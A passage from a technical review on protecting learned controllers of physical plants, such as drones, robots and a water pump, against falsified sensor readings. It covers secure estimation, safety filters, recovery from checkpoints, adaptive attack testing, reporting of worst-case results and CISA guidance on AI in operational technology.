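Making the list can take too long. The obvious method tries every possible set of false sensors. There are 462 such sets for 5 false sensors out of 11, but about 30 million for 10 out of 30. Mao and colleagues prove that the general problem is NP-hard. It becomes easy when at least 2q + 1 sensors can observe each of the plant's basic patterns of motion, because a majority vote across sensors can then recover each pattern separately.

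*Computationally Efficient Safe Control of Linear Systems under Severe Sensor Attacks* (Tan, Ong and colleagues, 2025) extends the voting method to attacks too severe for a simple majority. Its filter takes the worst surviving candidate for each pattern, even if those candidates could not all be true together. This avoids checking which candidates are compatible but makes the filter more cautious than necessary. In a simulation of an unstable system with 5 of 11 sensors under attack, the filter kept the system within its limits but altered the original commands more than the exact method did.

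In *Secure Safety Filter*, Tan, Sundar and colleagues (2025) flew a real quadrotor that had to stay within 3 metres of the centre along each axis. The filter received two copies of each horizontal position and speed, and the attacker altered one copy of one position. With an ordinary safety filter, the drone left the square when the attacker froze the reading at 2.5 metres, scaled it to a quarter or shifted it by 1.5 metres. Random noise did not push it out. The paper's new filter brought the drone back inside and kept it there under these attacks, although the drone flew more cautiously under the shift.

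The two copies came from the same estimator, so they differed only because of the attack. Two real sensors would disagree slightly even without an attack, so the filter would need wider margins. The attacks were also simple, and the drone followed waypoints without a learned controller. When no command was safe for every possible state, the drone received a command to stop moving, which works for a quadrotor but not for an aeroplane.

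### Choosing and testing the sensors

Designers start by listing every channel the monitor uses and marking which ones an attacker could alter. Channels that share a network link or a power supply do not count as independent.

Measurements that fail independently under ordinary faults can still be corrupted together by an attack. Bansal and colleagues let their safety layer use lane positions from the learned part of a self-driving car because lane detection and obstacle detection do not depend on each other's outputs. But both can use the same sensor inputs, so an altered camera image could mislead both.

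Agreement between learned components is weak evidence for the same reason. Al-Eryani tested a monitor that scored five software agents by how well their reports matched. The monitor cut the score of an agent that was simply wrong from 1.00 to 0.02, but when false measurements misled the agents consistently, no score fell below 0.48, even as the plant left its safe region.

The designer then looks for the smallest set of trusted sensors that can determine the safety-relevant quantity on its own. Finding this set is hard in general, but repeatedly adding the most useful remaining sensor found the optimum in all five of Al-Eryani's test cases. If the trusted sensors cannot determine the quantity on their own, the designer removes each possible set of 2q exposed channels in turn and checks whether the quantity can still be recovered.

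A yes-or-no result from that check is unreliable. Al-Eryani fitted a model to 400 samples from the six-cell network, with an error of 0.14%. The check gave three as the number of false channels the network could tolerate, but the true number was one. The model's small error had broken the exact symmetry that hid the pattern, so the pattern seemed visible in theory but would have been lost in any real noise.

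The remedy is to measure *how* visible the hidden states are. The margin γ is the smallest change in the remaining readings, after removing the worst 2q channels, for each unit of change in the safety-relevant quantity. If v is the largest total noise over the observation period, two states that fit the same readings can differ in that quantity by up to 2v/γ. To let the learned controller run freely up to a level τ₀ and switch at a higher level τ, the designer needs

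γ ≥ 2v / (τ − τ₀)

With a margin of 0.913, a free range up to 0.20 and a switching level of 0.30, the noise must stay below about 0.046. In the fitted model, ignoring margins below 0.001 brought the tolerated number back to one.

This calculation also links secure estimation to gradient-based attacks. The 2q condition covers a few sensors that may report anything, while a gradient-based attack usually changes every sensor by up to ε. Voting cannot remove an error that all the sensors share, but the designer can treat ε as extra noise and widen the margins. On one version of the six-cell network, the monitor tolerated errors of up to about 0.13 on every handset channel at once. A realistic threat model may need to allow for both kinds of error.

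### Allowing for estimation delay

The estimator needs several readings to determine the state, so its direct result describes the plant as it was a few steps earlier. With four readings, the result is three steps old. If the switch takes one more step, the unstable plant's switching limit falls from 4.09 to 1.83.

The monitor can avoid most of this loss by using the plant model and the known commands to calculate the present state. In the last row of the monitor comparison, where the monitor skipped this step, the plant left its safe region before the fallback took over.

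Calculating a state forward in time also increases any error in it. *Secure Safety Filter Design for Sampled-data Nonlinear Systems under Sensor Spoofing Attacks* (2025) bounds the error after one step by L·s + w, where s is the current error, L limits how fast nearby states separate, and w limits the disturbance. With L = 1.1 and w = 0.01, an error of 0.05 can double to about 0.10 in three steps. The switching limit must allow for that error as well as the time the calculation takes.

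### Recovery from past trusted data

After an alarm, the controller may have to work without some of its sensors. *A Framework for Checkpointing and Recovery of Hierarchical Cyber-Physical Systems* (2022) describes a method that prepares for this during normal operation:

1. The system regularly stores a state estimate that it trusts, called a checkpoint, and every command it sends afterwards.
2. When a detector raises an alarm, the system discards the suspect estimate and returns to the checkpoint.
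3. It applies the stored commands to a model of the plant, one step at a time, until it reaches the present.
4. The controller acts on the resulting estimate.

The checkpoint must be older than the attack, so its age depends on the detector's delay. If detection can take 30 steps, a checkpoint from 10 steps ago may already contain false data. But on the unstable plant, an error of 0.01 in a checkpoint from 30 steps ago grows to about 0.17 by the current step.

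The choice of which sensors to discard also matters. *Diagnosis-guided Attack Recovery for Securing Robotic Vehicles from Sensor Deception Attacks* (Dash, Karimibiuki and colleagues, 2022) describes tests of an existing recovery method that ignored all five of a drone's sensors when only two were under attack. During take-off, the drone climbed to 18 metres instead of 10. In a second attack during landing, it touched down 15 metres from its target, about three times the normal satellite-positioning error.

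Their own system, DeLorean, identifies which sensors are giving false readings and replaces only those readings with estimates from past data. Across four real and two simulated vehicles, it recovered from 93% of attacks on several sensors. It identified 96% of the attacked sensors and wrongly flagged 5% of the others. It cut deviations from the path by more than half compared with discarding every sensor. The diagnosis also double-checked each alarm, which reduced needless recoveries to a quarter of the number with three other diagnosis methods.

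DeLorean needs a separate attack detector and an attack-free start, and its tests assumed no obstacles in the vehicle's path. The test attacks imitated physical interference, such as false satellite signals, and did not use a controller's gradient.

Model predictions become less useful as an attack continues. On a version of CartPole with extra sensors, *Active Bayesian Inference for Robust Control under Sensor False Data Injection Attacks* (2026) found that recovery methods based on them got worse under long attacks and attacks on several sensors. The paper's own method, which actively gathers evidence about whether to believe each alarm, did substantially better.

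A few trusted measurements can keep errors from building up. In *Rigid-Covert GNSS Spoofing of UAV Swarms* (2026), a simulated attacker slowly shifts the satellite-derived positions of all the drones in a swarm together, so the distances between them still look right. At one centimetre per second, the position error reached 3.6 metres in 400 seconds. When some drones had a trusted position reference, the error stayed at about 0.45 metres for those drones and 0.56 metres for the others, which measured their distance to other drones.

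Recovery must also start when it is needed. *TRACER* (2026), a recovery system for adaptive cruise control, started recovery in all 60 attacked test runs, ten for each of six attack types. With only ten runs per type, the true failure rate for any one type could be as high as 26%. The success rate counts only attacked runs, so it doesn't measure how often recovery starts needlessly.

Some recovery controllers are learned. *SpecGuard* (2024) trains one to respect the mission's rules, such as limits on where a vehicle may go, while it recovers. The controller succeeded twice as often as five earlier methods on simulated vehicles, and used 13.6% to 15.3% more processor time on real ones. Unlike a verified fallback, it is another neural network that an attacker could target, so the defender has to test it against attacks too.

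## Testing the complete defended system

A network, a filter, a detector and a fallback can each pass their own tests while the system that combines them fails. The defender therefore has to test the complete system with adaptive attacks, which are designed to defeat the defences it contains. Testing with an attack computed for the undefended controller shows only whether the defence stops that attack. For example, the learned shield of Xiong and colleagues protected Hopper far less well when the search for attacks targeted the shielded controller.

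### The lesson from image classification

Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, examined nine defences for image classifiers that a leading machine-learning conference had accepted that year. Seven of them relied on gradient masking, which spoils the gradient that an attack follows but leaves the network's weaknesses in place. Athalye and colleagues broke six of the seven completely and one partly, within the original attack limits. The two defences that did not mask gradients both used adversarial training.

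By 2020, nearly every new defence came with an adaptive test, but the tests were often poor. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, circumvented all thirteen defences they studied. Many developers had reused an attack that beat an older defence without adapting it to the new one. The successful attacks were simpler than those in the original papers, but each needed careful tuning, and Tramèr and colleagues conclude that nobody can automate this work. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) describes the cycle of new defences and attacks as persistent. It judges that no current defence for deployed models that handle images and text satisfactorily combines scalability, provable guarantees and practicality.

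### How a controller can pass a bad test

Rounding can hide the gradient without making the controller robust. Suppose a filter rounds each reading to one of 16 evenly spaced levels from −1 to 1, and the controller multiplies the result by 10. The rounded value is constant between jumps, so the gradient is zero almost everywhere. PGD then has no gradient to follow, and a careless test would show perfect robustness. But near the jump at zero, a reading of 0.01 rounds to 0.067 and one of −0.01 rounds to −0.067. A false change of 0.02 therefore moves the action by 1.33, almost seven times the 0.2 it would have moved without the filter.

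A tester can get around rounding in a defence by computing the output with the rounding in place and the gradient as if it were absent. If a defence adds random noise, the tester can average the gradient over many draws of the noise. Athalye and colleagues used both methods.

Programming errors can also hide a weakness. The search used for the smoothness penalty relies on added noise to leave its starting point. *Robust Policy Optimization via Adversarial Importance Sampling* (Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou, 2026) found that the original code made this noise far too small early in training, when the attack budget was still tiny. Programs built on that code inherited the error. A test that used the same routine with a small budget would overstate robustness.

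Even a working search can optimize the wrong objective, such as the output of an untrained critic. An attack can also fail to account for the detector and trigger alarms that a better attack would avoid, or fail to account for the switch to the fallback and miss readings that would delay the switch.

### A larger test of control defences

Andam and colleagues re-tested defences for simulated robots against 2,328 learned attackers per controller, while most earlier work used 30 to 200. They used three types of attacker: Robust Sarsa, the learned adversary from 2021, and PA-AD. The table gives the reward without an attack and under the strongest attacker.

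| | HalfCheetah | Hopper | Walker2d |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smoothness penalty | 4,903 / 3,796 | 3,555 / 1,129 | 6,129 / 401 |
| Radial | 4,054 / 4,028 | 3,487 / 859 | 3,114 / 543 |
| ATLA | 5,401 / 343 | 3,261 / 869 | 6,132 / 222 |
| ATLA with PA-AD | 4,294 / 1,934 | 3,106 / 615 | 5,781 / 1,624 |
| WocaR-RL | 5,666 / −89 | 3,317 / 596 | 6,403 / 185 |
| Advis | 4,781 / 4,111 | 2,600 / 1,569 | 4,627 / 2,155 |

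Radial trains on the worst action probabilities that a false reading could cause. WocaR-RL trains an extra network to estimate the worst-case return. Advis, the paper's own method, estimates that return by reweighting recorded runs.

In the 2021 tests, ATLA without memory kept a reward of 2,213 on Walker2d and 2,170 on HalfCheetah. In these tests, it kept only 222 and 343. Stronger attacks probably explain part of the drop, but Andam and colleagues also rewrote the defences, used a newer simulator and trained ATLA for 2 million steps instead of 5 million. The smoothness penalty, however, did better on HalfCheetah than it had in 2021.

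Advis ranks first on all three robots, but its developers ran the comparison, so the ranking calls for some caution. They also tuned each method's settings against the full set of attackers they later used to report results, which tends to inflate every method's results. The evidence about attackers is more useful to a defender than the ranking.

The strongest attacker depended on the defence. On Walker2d, ATLA with PA-AD scored 4,701 under the 2021 type of adversary but only 1,624 under Robust Sarsa. Against Advis on the same robot, the 2021 type did the most damage. The most damaging settings also varied by defence. Andam and colleagues picked the most damaging 5% of 432 PA-AD settings for each of six defences, and the lists had little in common. A tester who tunes an adversary on one controller and reuses its settings on another may therefore underestimate how vulnerable the second controller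 is.

Testing all six methods took about 8,300 processor-hours per robot, or roughly 1,400 per method. A 64-core computer could test one method in about a day, which is practical for a small simulated robot. Starting with a smaller random sample of settings takes less computation. In one comparison, random samples of up to 56 settings found no attack stronger than the full search's best, but they came closer to it as the samples grew.

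### A test order

The tests should run from cheap to expensive, with every defence switched on from the start.

| Test | Suspicious result | Likely cause |
|---|---|---|
| 1. No attack | Reward far below the undefended controller's, or actions that hardly change | The defence disrupts control, or the controller ignores its sensors |
| 2. Random noise | Noise does more damage than a gradient attack of the same size | The gradient attack is not working |
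| 3. FGSM and PGD | More steps or a larger budget do no more damage | Masked gradients or an unsuitable objective |
| 4. Learned adversary against the whole loop | It does less damage than a gradient attack | Too little training or poor settings |
| 5. Black-box search | It moves the action further than a white-box attack does | Masked gradients |
| 6. Hardware | The same attack has a different effect than in simulation | Delays or physics missing from the simulator |

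The first test matters because some filters and detectors cost more reward than the attacks they should stop, as Mohan and colleagues found.

Some warning signs of gradient masking in image classifiers can mislead when applied to controllers. Athalye and colleagues treat a one-step attack that beats a many-step attack as one such sign. With a controller, both attacks may maximise the change in the action while the tester measures reward. On the simulated power grid, FGSM lowered an undefended controller's reward more than PGD did, even though the controller's gradient was not masked. A fair comparison of the two attacks uses the quantity they maximise.

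The same applies to the black-box test. A learned adversary needs no gradients, and it often beats gradient attacks even when the defense doesn't mask gradients, because it plans ahead. To check for masking, the tester should run the black-box search and the gradient attack on the same sensor reading, with the same budget and objective. *Measuring the False Sense of Security* (2022) makes this comparison for image classifiers, using a search that estimates the gradient from the network's outputs alone. If a network is truly robust, a stronger attack should not cause a large drop in accuracy.

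The tester should also raise the budget until the controller fails. A controller that depends on its readings must fail at some point, so if a controller never fails, either it doesn't use its readings or the attack is broken. Against Robust Sarsa on HalfCheetah, Radial scored 4,035 at a budget of 0.05 and 4,028 at 0.15. Radial may be very robust in this range, but only tests at larger budgets could rule out a weak attack. Failure at a huge budget may not be the controller's fault, since Schott and colleagues point out that some attacks make the task impossible for any policy.

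The learned adversary needs the most work. It trains with the filter, detector, monitor and fallback all running, and it should see their internal values, such as the detector's running total and which controller is in charge. Without these values, it cannot learn to wait until the total falls. The tester should train separate adversaries for at least three goals, which are lowering the reward, breaking a safety limit without an alarm, and forcing needless use of the fallback. *Keep on Going* suggests also training an adversary that can attack at only a few time steps, because a humanoid robot is vulnerable at few moments and changes made while it is stable have little effect.

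The adversary's reward also needs checking. Shi and colleagues tried five versions of it on a walking robot, and with two of them the adversary never made the robot fall. A tester who had used only one of those two would have concluded that the robot was safe.

Hardware tests come last because they can cause damage. The tester feeds false readings to the controller on a test rig, starting with a small attack budget and raising it in steps. An independent stop, which must not use the altered readings, ends the run before any damage occurs. These precautions also limit what the test can show. In simulation, Shi and colleagues' adversary learned to steer the robot to the edge of a staircase before making it fall. They attacked the real robot only on flat ground, so the hardware results provide little evidence about attacks near stairs.

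### What to report

An evaluation should report the worst reward across attackers alongside the natural reward, because averages can hide catastrophic failures. Andam and colleagues compared five controllers under 432 attackers. A controller that failed catastrophically under some attackers scored better on both the mean and the median than one that never failed this way.

A single worst result can also depend on one lucky attacker. It is therefore useful to report the conditional value at risk (CVaR) as well, which is the average reward under the worst 1% or 5% of attackers. With 2,328 attackers, the worst 1% is the 23 most damaging. On Walker2d, Advis had a higher average reward than the smoothness penalty over the worst 1% to 2% of attackers, but a lower one when the average included more attackers. An operator who fears a determined attacker should give more weight to the average over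 the worst 1% to 2%.

Averages over episodes also need care. Andam and colleagues report the mean of the middle half of episodes, which leaves out the worst quarter. For the smoothness penalty on Walker2d, that mean was 401 but the standard deviation was 2,097, so results varied widely between episodes under the same attacker. Counting safety violations over all episodes would include the worst ones.

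The defender should also report:

- false alarms per day or month, measured without an attack;
- the share of time in fallback, both in normal operation and under an attack that tries to force it;
- the slowest response of the whole chain, from sensor to actuator, because one late command can matter more than a good average;
- rewards and violations at several budgets, which show whether performance declines gradually or collapses.

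The defender should test several networks trained the same way, because training starts from random weights and explores at random, and can produce a sound network in one run and a fragile one in another. If one network in five is fragile, testing a single network misses the problem 80% of the time. Testing five misses it 33% of the time, and it takes 14 to bring that below 5%. Zhang and colleagues reported the median of 21 training runs for this reason, but a median doesn't show how bad the worst runs were, so the defender should report the full range. The operator also has to test the exact weights that will go into service, and test again after any retraining.

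### Why failure rates do not multiply

If a detector misses 10% of attacks and the controller fails under 20% of attacks, multiplying the two rates gives the complete system's failure rate, 2%, only if the two failures are independent.

Suppose that, in a fixed set of 1,000 attacks, the detector misses 100 and the controller fails under 200. If the failures are independent, about 20 attacks get past both. But the overlap could be anywhere from zero to all 100 missed attacks, which would give a failure rate of 10%. The two separate percentages don't determine the overlap, so the defender has to run both defences together and count the attacks that get past both.

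Even an accurate count applies only to the attacks tested. A real attacker chooses the input and needs only one that passes both defences. If each attempt independently has a 2% chance of success, an attacker who rehearses 100 attempts on a copy of the system has an 87% chance of finding one that works, without triggering an alarm at the real plant. In the CartPole tests by Franzmeyer and colleagues, a fixed set of ordinary attacks would have produced a failure rate of zero, but the hidden attacks almost always got through.

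Adding a defence can also weaken an existing one. Tramèr and colleagues found that many defences combined with adversarial training were less robust than adversarial training alone. The attacks used in training often failed to get through the added defence, so the network was trained on attacks that were too weak. A defender should therefore test the system with each defence removed, to check that each one makes the system more robust.

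### A sample acceptance record

This record is an illustration. The controller, the requirements and all the figures are fictional.

Once a second, a learned controller sets the pump that fills a water tank. An attacker can alter the level reading by up to 5 centimetres but cannot reach a float switch that stops the pump when the tank is full. The system also has a CUSUM detector and a PID fallback. The team trained five networks with the same procedure and then trained 400 adversaries against each complete system. The last column shows the worst result among the five networks for each measure.

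| Measure | Requirement | Median | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward without an attack (undefended = 100) | At least 95 | 98 | 96 |
| Lowest reward, 2.5 cm budget | At least 85 | 93 | 90 |
| Lowest reward, 5 cm budget | At least 70 | 81 | 74 |
| Lowest reward, 10 cm budget | Report only | 52 | 17 |
| Days with too little water, out of 3,000 under attack at 5 cm | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| False alarms in 12 months of recordings | At most 6 | 2 | 4 |
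| Time in fallback, no attack | At most 2% | 0.5% | 0.9% |
| Time in fallback, attack that forces it | Report only | 31% | 44% |
| Slowest response | At most 100 ms | 38 ms | 41 ms |

With six false alarms in a year, the team could still be 95% confident that the true rate is below one a month. The black-box search never moved the pump command further than the gradient attack did, so the team found no sign of masked gradients.

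The defended system was rejected for unattended operation because, with one network, the tank ran too low on four days. The adversary had kept the level reading too high, but by too little for the detector to flag. The monitor used the same reading, so it switched to the fallback too late.

The other four networks had no such days, but installing one of them might not remove the weakness. The late switch came from the monitor, which all five systems share, so the adversaries may have failed to find the same weakness in the other four. The team will add a second float switch near the bottom of the tank, connect it directly to the monitor, and repeat every test with new adversaries. Until then, the controller may only recommend pump settings for a human operator to approve.

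### What official guidance asks for

*Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (CISA, 2025) is voluntary guidance for operators of critical infrastructure on using AI in operational technology, the computers that monitor and control physical equipment. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) wrote it with the US National Security Agency (NSA), the FBI, the Australian Signals Directorate and agencies from Canada, Germany, the Netherlands, New Zealand and the UK. In its summary, NSA (2025) advises operators to use AI only when clear benefits outweigh the risks.

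The guidance advises operators to limit AI's active control of equipment without a human in the loop. It warns that problems can escalate before operators notice them, and it suggests safety thresholds and alternative sensors as points where a person can step in. A person has time to approve a pump setting but can't approve every command to a robot that receives a hundred a second. For systems this fast, human approval would have to cover slower decisions, such as whether the network may resume control after a fallback.

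CISA and its partners give advice on failsafes that closely matches the hybrid designs. They ask for a way to return to conventional automation or manual control, thresholds that trigger the return, and a plan for bypassing a failed AI system. They recommend testing first on dedicated equipment, then on realistic systems that include real hardware, and only then in the working plant. They also advise operators to check response times and compare the number of false alarms with the number of real events.

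The guidance covers adversarial inputs in far less detail. The term appears once, as an example of a threat that operators should add to their threat models. The guidance sets no attack budget and does not specify whether testers should assume the attacker knows the network's weights. It also gives no attack methods for testing controllers, no number of training runs and no pass mark. An operator could follow the general testing advice using only random noise and never learn how the controller responds to an error chosen by an attacker.

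The guidance recommends regular red teaming, in which testers act as attackers, but does not specify a method. An experiment by Shi and colleagues shows why the method matters. They gave 100 volunteers with a background in robotics five minutes each to topple a simulated walking robot with pushes and false commands. Only three succeeded, and their average attack times ranged from 4.0 to 11.5 seconds. A learned adversary with similar restrictions took 1.38 seconds. Five minutes is short, but a red team that relied on human intuition could easily have approved this controller.

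CISA and its partners say that current international AI standards mostly suit office and business computing and that few address operational technology. They point operators to three documents from the European standards body ETSI, including baseline security requirements for AI systems, and note that the standards are changing quickly. An operator should therefore check the sector's current rules before writing requirements into an acceptance record. The operator should also set the attack budget and pass marks for the particular plant.
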